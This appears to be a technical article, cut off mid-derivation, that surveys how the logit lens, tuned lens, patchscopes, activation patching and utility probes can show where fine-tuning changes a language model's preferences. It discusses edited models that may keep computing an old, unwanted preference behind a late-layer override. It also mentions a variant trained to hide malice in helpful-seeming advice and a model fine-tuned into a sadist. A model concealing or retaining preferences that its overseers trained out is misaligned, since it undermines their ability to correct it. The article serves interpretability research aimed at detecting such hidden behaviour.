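# Reading a language model layer by layer to find where an edited preference departs from the original

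## What does it mean to ask where in a model a preference changed?

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, and developers often train a finished model further to change how it answers. Sometimes they want to change a preference. Suppose a model reads descriptions of two outcomes, X and Y, and, when asked which it would prefer, answers X. Its developers then train it on thousands of examples of the choices they would rather see, and when they ask again, it answers Y.

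A language model produces an answer to a question through a fixed sequence of a few dozen steps, called layers. When a model that ranked X above Y is trained to prefer Y, the middle layers of the edited model (the model after training) may already rank Y above X. Or they may still rank X above Y, as they did in the original model, while the last few layers reverse the ranking. Testing only the model's answers cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters to someone who has trained an unwanted preference out of a model, because in the second case the model still computes the old preference and might act on it again.

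### From question to answer

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers then revise that vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the usual way of picturing this. Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. The attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward block then processes the vector at one position by itself. Writing $x^{l}$ for the vector after layer $l$:

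$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. For a question with the answers A and B, the useful quantity is the margin, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a margin of 1 in favour of A gives A about 73% of their combined probability.

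Because layers only add to the vector they receive, the final vector is a sum of their contributions, and so is the margin, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. Anyone with access to the model's internals can calculate how much each layer contributed. Comparing the two models this way shows which contributions changed, but not why, because a late layer's output depends on what earlier layers added. Layer 30 may contribute something new because training altered layer 30, or because layer 30 is unchanged but its input is different. So "where did the preference change?" can mean where the difference becomes readable or which layers cause it, and these two questions can have different answers.

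Researchers can read what a middle layer's vector seems to contain with a trained probe, or with the logit lens or tuned lens, which turn the vector into token scores. To find what the vector causes, they have to intervene. The basic tool is activation patching, which replaces activations (the vectors inside a running model) in one run with those from another run or model and measures the effect on the output. Reading a vector and patching it are related but separate measurements. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches activation patching, gives a small example. A model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is copied in, the model answers "Paris" instead. Yet the logit lens ranks "France" first for that same vector and "Paris" only third.

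*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds that the direction of copying matters. With an edited preference, a researcher can run both models on the same question and put the edited model's middle-layer vectors into the original. If the answer changes to Y, those vectors were sufficient for the new choice. Putting the original's vectors into the edited model tests whether the edited vectors were necessary, and neither result implies the other. A vector taken at layer 20 depends on all the earlier layers, so a successful patch there does not show that the preference changed at layer 20.

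### What training does to the weights

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example responses that the model should imitate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on pairs of responses. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the starting model as the reference, and gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. LoRA instead specifies which numbers training can change. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original weight matrices. For each matrix they adapt, they train a pair of thin matrices and add their product to the original.

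Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both score the model's outputs. Unless the developer freezes some layers or adds another term to the objective, neither specifies how deep in the model the change should occur.

### Measuring a preference

Many later studies use the method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers describe outcomes in short sentences, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You receive a horse", then give a model two of them as options A and B and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. They present each pair in both orders and typically repeat each prompt ten times, with some randomness in the sampling.

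Each question is asked in both orders because models without a strong preference often stick to one letter. If a model answers "A" all ten times with the horse first and all ten times with the kayak first, it has chosen each outcome ten times. The average is 50%, which correctly describes indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities based on these averages predicted held-out choices markedly better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) estimates the same bias as a separate term and removes it. It also makes the model carry out the task it picks, so that the choice has a consequence.

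From the votes, researchers fit a utility: a number for each outcome, such that higher numbers go with outcomes the model tends to choose. The usual choice is a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome $o$ as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

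Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that lies below $z$. In an invented example, the horse has mean 0.9, the kayak has mean 0.3 and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 0.6 / 1, and $\Phi(0.6)$ is about 0.73, so the model should pick the horse about 73% of the time. If training moves the horse's mean to 0.2 and the kayak's to 0.7, the fraction becomes −0.5 and the model should pick the horse only about 31% of the time.

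Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and a Thurstonian model describes preferences over all of them with a thousand numbers, usually after researchers have asked about only a fraction of the pairs. With fewer outcomes, researchers can ask about every pair, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) did by putting all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to a language model ten times each. Some choices will not fit the resulting utilities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) objects to using a single ranking, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between fitted utilities and behaviour. Fitted utilities summarize a language model's answers and may or may not correspond to anything inside it. Researchers investigate this by training probes to predict utilities from activations, as *Probing Persona-Dependent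 Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does.

### The citizen-assembly experiment

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities, with the explicit aim of reshaping the preferences underneath its behaviour. They took their target from a simulation of a citizen assembly, a body of ordinary people who deliberate on contested questions. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, vote in character as each one. The share of votes for an option became the target probability $p$.

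They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 10,196 such questions. The main part of the training objective is

$$-p\log P(\mathrm{A}) - (1-p)\log P(\mathrm{B})$$

which is lowest when the model's own probabilities for the two letters match the assembly's split. On 2,550 questions held out for testing, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

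That is a large effect, but the original model already sided with the assembly on nearly three quarters of the test questions, so most of them may have no reversal to locate. The gain of 17.4 points means that the two models disagree on at least about 440 of the 2,550 test questions, and a layer-by-layer comparison would have to concentrate on those. The test questions were also similar to the training questions. All 12,746 questions came from a pool of 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average, and the test questions were mostly new pairings of outcomes already used in training.

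Agreement with the assembly measures the model's output, and so does the drop in political bias that Mazeika and colleagues report, which they computed from forced choices about policies. The objective rewards the right letter, so a model that re-evaluates the outcomes in its middle layers would score the same as one that evaluates them as before and swaps the letters at the end.

Two details of the training affect where in the model the change could be. Mazeika and colleagues froze the unembedding, so the change must come before it. They also penalized differences between the edited model's vectors and the original's at every layer on general instruction-following text. An early change also alters the vectors in later layers, so it is penalized at each of them, whereas a change in the last two layers of 32 is penalized at most twice. This could have pushed the edit towards the end of the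 model. But the penalty applied only to general text, not to the preference questions, so an early change that had no effect on general text would have incurred no penalty.

### Four places the change could be

In a *late override*, the middle layers of the edited model still favour the old option and the last layers reverse it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few steps of further training on a related task restored the hidden capability. That work studied capabilities rather than preferences, and a wrapper need not sit in the last layers. If a late override of a preference behaves similarly, the old choice should return wherever the cue for the override is missing, for instance in a long free-form answer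 instead of a single letter, and a little unrelated fine-tuning might be enough to remove the override.

In a *mid-layer rewrite*, the middle layers of the edited model already favour the new option. Unlike with a late patch, the new preference should then appear in any format that draws on the same middle-layer evaluation, including formats not used in training, and should survive modest further training. The distinction comes from *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026). Deng forced two models to invert their answers and described the result as a late patch in one and a rewrite in the other. The "preferences" in that study were margins between a right and a wrong answer to questions that depend on things like negation, not utilities over outcomes.

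The change could also be *spread over depth*, with early, middle and late layers each altered a little and each relying on the others. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. Zhou put the late layers of fine-tuned models on top of the original model's earlier layers and measured which next token the combination favoured. The late layers of a model fine-tuned on mathematics worked about as well as they did on their own model's earlier layers, but those of several models fine-tuned to follow instructions lost much of their effect. If a preference edit resembles instruction tuning, removing or retraining one block of layers should not fully undo it. The preference should fade gradually as inputs become less like the training data, though this is the vaguest of the four predictions and so the hardest to refute.

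The last possibility is a change in *how the model reads the question*. The model may evaluate the horse and the kayak as before, but now interpret "which would you prefer?" as something closer to "which would the assembly prefer?". Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a change of roughly this kind when comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether statements were true, so again these were not preferences. From the middle of the network onwards, copying the vectors at the positions after the text (the question and the cue for the answer) carried the change from one model to the other, but copying the vectors of the text itself did not. If an edited preference changed in this way, the model's answers should depend on how the question is worded.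 The trained wording should produce assembly-like answers even about outcomes that were not in training, and a differently worded question about the same horse and kayak should bring back the old choice.

This possibility can overlap with the other three because it concerns token positions as well as depth. If the edited model processes the question differently in its early layers, the new option could lead from the middle layers onwards at the final position, where the answer forms. Someone looking only at that position would mistake this for a mid-layer rewrite.

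All of these are predictions, not findings. Mazeika and colleagues took one measurement outside the A/B format. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and counted how often the model named the option with the highest utility. The share fell from 36.6% in the original model to 30.0% in the edited one, which they read as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. A late override confined to the letters A and B would lower this score, since free-form answers would still follow the old utilities, but perhaps not by much if the edit left most of the rankings in those questions unchanged. The 6.6-point fall is compatible with either an override or a rewrite that did some incidental damage.

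## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens read an answer from a middle layer?

A language model normally applies its unembedding once, after the last layer. A researcher can apply it at any layer, because the residual stream has the same number of entries throughout. Since layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the vector after layer $l$ plus whatever the later layers add:

$$x^{L} = x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}^{k}+\mathrm{FFN}^{k}\right)$$

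The logit lens leaves out the sum. It treats the middle-layer vector as if it were the final one, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{l}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x^{l})$$

The unembedding contains one vector $u$ for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of $u$ with the normalised residual stream. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use this to write the margin between the answers A and B at layer $l$ as a single dot product:

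$$m^{l} = \mathrm{Norm}(x^{l})\cdot(u_A-u_B)$$

Suppose A is the horse and B is the kayak. A margin of 0.5 at layer 20 and −1 at the last layer would mean that the reading at layer 20 gave the horse 62% and the kayak 38%, but the model's final answer was the kayak. A late override would produce this pattern. Because of the normalisation, the change in margin from one layer to the next only approximates that layer's contribution to the final answer.

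nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method in a blog post about GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 48 layers. In the earliest layers the top-ranked tokens were often nonsense. Next came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the network there was usually a fairly good guess, which the later layers refined. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before it showed the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and later a comma, when the correct continuation was "billion".

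The lens almost never showed the token that the model had just read. In one test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word stayed far down the lens's ranking until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, but the lens did not show it at the position where the prediction formed.

The logit lens could have failed, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs. The unembedding would then turn every middle-layer vector into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to keep the same coordinates. The usual penalty on large weights during training also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

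### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it did badly on several later open models. On a sample text, it produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2.

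Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the logit lens can misread a middle layer. First, it replaces the contributions of the later layers with zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every input, the model can come to rely on this constant, which the lens removes. Second, the unembedding fits only the last layer's coordinates, and the coordinates change between layers. The same feature can have a different direction at layer 5 than at layer 30, and a few entries of the hidden state can be extremely large in some layers but not in others.

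The errors are also systematic. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's final output probabilities over a large sample of text, then measured the gap between the two averages with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the gap between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family that differ about 75-fold in size, is 0.0068 bits.

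On a two-answer question, this kind of error can look like a preference. Chlenski and colleagues measured the margin between "true" and "false" in five open models answering questions about a passage. The margin was already far from zero before the first layer, where the vector represents only the token that opens the assistant's reply. That token is the same for every question, so the margin there does not depend on the passage.

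### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to translate each layer's vector into the last layer's coordinates before applying the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x^{l}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l\,x^{l}+b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, and the matrix $A_l$ corrects for the drift. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train a separate pair for each layer to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. Each pair initially changes nothing, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each.

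The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, not the correct next token. A lens trained on correct answers might learn facts or skills that the model lacks. If the model is going to output a comma, training doesn't reward the tuned lens for predicting "billion", even when "billion" is correct.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It had much less bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity, a measure of how badly predictions fit real text. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports how often each lens's top-ranked token was the actual next token at each layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0. The figures cover 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text.

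| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The logit lens takes until layer 5 to roughly match the tuned lens's reading at layer 0. By layers 9 and 10, it is only about one layer behind. Both lenses improve fastest from layer 7 to layer 9. The choice of lens therefore strongly affects where the answer first becomes readable, but has much less effect on where the readings change fastest.

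A lens could give accurate readings by relying on features that the model itself does not use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the tuned lens. They erased each direction by setting it to its average value, first for the lens and then inside the running model, and compared the effects on the two outputs. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the effects was 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. Even directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model. In Pythia 160M, interventions also tended to push the lens's and the model's outputs the same way, especially in later layers, and this agreement was stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These tests used ordinary text and the whole vocabulary, so a lens that does well on them can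 still be wrong about the margin between two particular letters.

Two checks from 2026 suggest that the choice of lens often matters little. In one, Chlenski and colleagues first used the logit lens to find the depth at which different models' margins begin to agree. They then repeated the analysis with tuned lenses on 100 new prompts, and the results hardly changed. They call the check exploratory because it used a single random seed and only some of the layers. It also measured agreement with a correlation, which stays the same if one lens adds a constant to every margin. Such a constant could turn a lean towards the horse into a lean towards the kayak, so the check is little evidence that a lens gets the sign of a margin right.

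The other check is in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which classified each reading by whether it favoured the correct answer to a problem. The two lenses gave the same classification at least 99.2% of the time on four combinations of model and benchmark. But the tuned lenses were trained on only 30 examples, which is very little for a matrix with millions of entries. If training started from the logit lens, the tuned lenses may have remained similar to it.

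### Common words in the early layers

The tuned lens produces sensible-looking tokens in early layers where the logit lens produces noise, but the model may not have formed a guess there. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four open models reading Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language, words like "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top-ranked tokens had changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the same layers instead.

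Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses. Early layers have gathered little context, so a common word is the guess most likely to be right. But the same logic applies to the lens. When a lens trained to match the final output is given a vector with little information about the next word, it does best by predicting the average distribution, where a common word always ranks first.

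They ran two tests to rule this out. In the first, the average probability that the lens gave each token matched the average in the model's final output. This shows that the lens does not inflate common words overall, but a lens that ignored its input and always returned the average distribution would also pass. The second test is more convincing. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the word "the" weighted a thousand times less in the training objective, so that predicting it would do little to reduce the loss. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. This suggests that something in the early vectors favours the word, though the test covers only one word.

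Gupta and colleagues also argue that common words dominate only the early layers, whereas a fault in training the lenses would affect all layers equally, because every lens has the same objective. This argument is weaker, because a lens would also stop falling back on the average as the vectors became more informative. On a preference question, an early lean towards "A" could simply reflect that "A" is a more common token than "B".

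### The pattern differs from model to model

Even with a good lens, the curve can differ between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found this in *Steering off Course* while testing DoLa, a method meant to make models more factual. DoLa compares the final probabilities with a logit-lens reading from an earlier layer and boosts the tokens that have gained the most. It is based on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually over the layers, and its inventors had tested it only on the first generation of Meta's Llama models.

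Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy at picking the single correct answer rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not change in five models and fell in the other three, including a drop from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

The lens readings suggest why. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed close to zero for much of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer, so earlier layers added little to the comparison. That layer and the shape of the curves varied by model. These were factual questions, but at least one lesson applies to preferences too. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it has a value even at layers where neither answer is a likely output. If "A" and "B" both rank in the thousands at layer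 8, the margin between them means very little.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar transition with the tuned lens. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the later layers then determined which of them became the answer. They confirmed this without a lens, by activation patching. They ran the model on a question about the sentiment of a sentence, with the answers "positive" and "negative", and copied the vector at the answer position into the same layer while the model was answering a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

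In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because it ranked "neutral", which was not one of the options, among the top answers to the sentiment questions.

### Patchscopes

Both lenses skip the layers between the one being read and the output. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses those layers to decode the vector. The method runs the original question and copies the vector from one layer. It then runs a second, unrelated prompt, replaces a placeholder's vector with the copied one, and lets the model continue as usual. When the goal is to read a next-token prediction, the second prompt is a list of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. This repetition should lead the model to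 output whatever token the inserted vector represents. The two lenses are special cases of this method that move the vector directly to the last layer, the tuned lens with a trained correction and the logit lens without one.

From layer 10 onwards, the repetition prompt recovered the model's eventual top token more often than either lens did, in tests on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. In the first ten layers all three methods did poorly, though the tuned lens did slightly better than the other two.

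A patchscope can also extract information other than the next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the vector for a company's name into a second prompt, written to elicit the name of its chief executive. GPT-J produced the right name 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a trained probe. The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if it appeared after inserting the vector at any layer of the second prompt. For a preference, the second prompt could elicit the chosen outcome in words, which would avoid using the letters A and B.

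The extra layers are also the method's weak point because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues note, they can add information that the copied vector did not contain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares the logit lens with a patchscope over 8,864 steps of written reasoning. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps about whether the reading favoured the correct answer. In the remaining cases, only the patchscope found the correct answer. The paper takes this to mean that the lens misses information. But agreement was no better at the final layers (74.7%), where the lens matches the model's actual output more than 99% of the time. So in roughly a quarter of cases the patchscope favoured an answer that the model was not about to give. It may have detected knowledge that the model did not use, or the extra layers may have supplied the answer.

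This ambiguity matters for an edited preference because the late layers may be reversing the old one. If so, they might also reverse it inside the patchscope, and we would miss the old preference in the middle layers.

### What a reading means

Lincroft and colleagues describe a lens reading as the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. This is literally true of the logit lens, which gives the output the model would produce if all later layers added nothing. The reading can be a poor guide to what the vector contains, because the model never stops early in normal use and was not trained to.

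A tuned-lens reading is closer to a forecast, because the lens is trained to predict the final output, and so it could hide a late override. Suppose an edited model ranks the horse above the kayak up to layer 28 and then reliably swaps them. A tuned lens trained on that model's answers to preference questions could learn the swap and report "kayak" at layer 20. Training the lens on general text, as Belrose and colleagues did, makes this less likely, but it doesn't resolve which lens to use when comparing two models.

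Neither lens shows what the later layers use. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token at layer 10, and they may depend on information that never appears as a top-ranked token, as with "plasma" in GPT-2. The lenses are likely to miss such information on preference questions, because to answer "A" a model has to evaluate the horse and the kayak and also connect the better one to its letter. If it evaluates the outcomes at layer 12 and makes the connection at layer 18, the margin between "A" and "B" will be close to zero at layer 15, even though the model has already ranked the two outcomes. Finding that ranking requires a reader trained to look for an outcome's value instead of a letter, such as a probe.

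## In which layers can a trained probe read a model's preferences?

Researchers can train a probe to predict any quantity from a layer's activations, including the utility of an outcome. Unlike a lens, a utility probe can find an evaluation before the model turns it into an answer token, or in a prompt where the model isn't choosing anything.

To fit one, researchers first estimate a utility $\mu_i$ for each option from the model's forced choices. They then give the model each option by itself and record the residual stream after layer $l$ at a fixed token position. Finally, they look for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

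$$\sum_i\left(\mu_i-w\cdot x_i^{l}-b\right)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small. The residual stream of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 5,376 entries, and the probe has a weight for each. Without the penalty, it could fit a few thousand examples perfectly and learn no general pattern. Researchers choose $\alpha$ on validation examples, test the probe on options left out of training, and repeat this at every layer.

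### Predicting which tasks a model will choose

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, gives the fullest account of where a preference can be read. They studied preferences over tasks rather than outcomes. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B (a larger open model from Alibaba) two tasks at a time and had each model choose one and carry it out. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests.

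The probes read the activations at the end of the user's message, in prompts that contained a single task. For a maths problem, the probe estimates how readily the model would choose it over other tasks, whereas a lens on the same prompt would mostly show how the solution begins. On held-out tasks, the correlation $r$ between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen (1 would be perfect agreement). In an earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a Gemma probe with a similar correlation ($r$ = 0.86) picked the preferred task of a pair 77% of the time, and the fitted utilities themselves would be right only about 87% of the time.

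Gemma strongly prefers maths to harmful requests, so a probe could predict its utilities well just by detecting a task's topic. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model represents how much it likes a task. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations did better. Their advantage grew when the test tasks came from a topic left out of training, where $r$ was still 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

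More convincing evidence comes from changing the preference while keeping the task the same. When a prompt included a line such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks changed along with the model's choices ($r$ of about 0.95). A single sentence in a ten-sentence biography was enough to change the scores. With Gemma, the probe ranked the task matching that sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

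Gilg and colleagues also gave Gemma the persona of a man who enjoys cruelty. Its utilities under this prompt had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default Assistant, the character the model plays without any such prompt. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should therefore have had a correlation of about −0.15 with the persona's utilities. The Assistant's probe reached +0.24, which is weak but positive. When the model's reply was already filled in, the probe rated harmful tasks below harmless ones for the Assistant and above them for the evil persona, whereas the text-encoder probe rated them below for both. This reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

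The readings for the evil persona come from layer 32 of Gemma's 62 layers. So when a prompt changes a preference, at least part of the change is already present halfway through the model. These readings don't show whether this also holds when training changes the preference.

### How readability changes with depth

The correlation is already about 0.6 at layer 2 of Gemma and rises smoothly from there, with no single layer where the preference appears. It levels off between layers 26 and 35, then declines slowly up to layer 59, the last one tested.

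Probes trained on layers 2 to 17 use directions nearly unrelated to those of probes trained on layer 29 onwards, and they work badly on the later layers' activations. From about layer 26, the directions agree, and a probe trained on one of these layers also works on the others. The early probes may rely mostly on what a task is about, which would explain both their moderate accuracy and their different directions.

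Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of the utility that a Thurstonian model assigns to an outcome, such as receiving a kayak, using only the activations on the outcome's description. Test error fell with depth and was lower in larger models, where the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted separately to each outcome. Models may compute a utility on the way to their answer, which would explain this trend. The trend could also arise because deeper layers and larger models represent the outcome in more detail, which would help a probe that relies on the description. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* that a very different kind of preference, for "men and women" over "women and men", is also partly readable in middle-to-late layers.

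### Readable in one layer, used in another

A probe can show that a layer contains information without showing that the model uses it. To find where Gemma uses its preferences, Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it ran. They added the probe's direction at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. At layer 23, reversing the signs moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The added vector was only 6% as long as a typical residual-stream vector, and a random vector of the same length had no effect.

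They also used activation patching. They copied the vector at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, from a prompt with two tasks in one order into a prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order, and counted how often the choice flipped. The three measurements work best at different depths:

| Measurement on Gemma-3-27B | Layers |
|---|---|
| Probe at the end-of-turn token | Readable from layer 2, best at 26–35, still readable at 59 |
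| Steering the task descriptions | Effective at 17–26, strongest at 23 |
| Patching the end-of-turn token | Flips most choices at 28–34, almost none up to 24 or from 35 |

These results suggest that Gemma evaluates the tasks while processing their descriptions, then gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, where later layers read it. Patching flipped about 31% of choices when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, and 84% when the tasks were the same. The copied vector therefore seems to encode both which position to pick and something about the particular tasks. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

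If this account is right, it explains why steering works best at layer 23 but the probe generalises best at layer 32. By layer 32, the end-of-turn token holds a summary that a probe can easily read, but the model has already extracted the relevant information from the descriptions, so changing them has little effect. From layer 35, even replacing the end-of-turn vector has almost no effect, although a probe can still read the preference there. The earlier report found that steering with the direction from a layer-31 probe had only a weak effect, shifting choices by about 17% on pairs where Gemma had no firm preference.

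Finding the old preference at layer 40 of an edited model would therefore not be enough to show that it still influences the answer, because it could be left over from an earlier step.

Steering also shows only that a direction can change the choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from every token's vector, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, even at layer 23. The model evidently has other ways to reach its choice. Gilg and colleagues mention that removing one direction out of thousands may be too small a change to matter, but this is hard to reconcile with their control experiment, in which removing a single random direction changed 4–25% of choices.

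A probe's accuracy did not predict its effect on choices, and Qwen shows this most clearly. Qwen's probe at layer 38 was more accurate than Gemma's at layer 23 (0.946 against 0.874), but steering at those layers moved the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering at the other five layers tested in Qwen worked no better. With much larger vectors at layer 38, the shift stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not grow steadily with the size of the vector. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and this may make steering less effective.

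### Old probes on fine-tuned models

So far, the preferences changed because the prompt did. Gilg and colleagues also applied probes from original models to fine-tuned ones, with mixed results.

In the first experiment, the original was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Mazeika and colleagues trained on the citizen assembly's votes. Other researchers had used LoRA to give it various characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful. Gilg and colleagues measured each variant's utilities on 1,000 tasks. They trained a probe on the original model and applied it to the variants' activations, with no character prompt. For all eleven characters, the probe's predictions matched the variant's utilities more closely than the original's utilities did. The largest improvement was for a variant trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with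 the original's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions.

A probe that still read the original preferences should have had a correlation near −0.14 with the malicious variant's utilities, so the observed 0.25 is some evidence that training changed the evaluation in the middle layers while leaving its direction partly intact. But the comparison uses the best of five layers for each character, which favours the probe, and a correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

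The second experiment had almost the opposite result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, after which it chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. A new probe trained on the sadist's activations predicted its utilities with $r$ = 0.71. The default Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with $r$ = −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's with $r$ = 0.05. The corresponding correlations for personas created by prompts in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.7.

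Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the Assistant's. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because they also gave the fine-tuned model the sadist prompt when they recorded its activations. The comparison also covers only one fine-tuned model, from the family in which steering failed.

### Why an old probe can fail

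A probe can fail on an edited model because the preference changed or because the model now encodes the same preference differently. Suppose fine-tuning multiplied every vector at layer 20 by a rotation matrix $R$, and the later layers adapted to it. The old probe would compute $w\cdot(Rx)$, which may have little to do with the old score $w\cdot x$. But a new probe with the weights $Rw$ would recover that score exactly:

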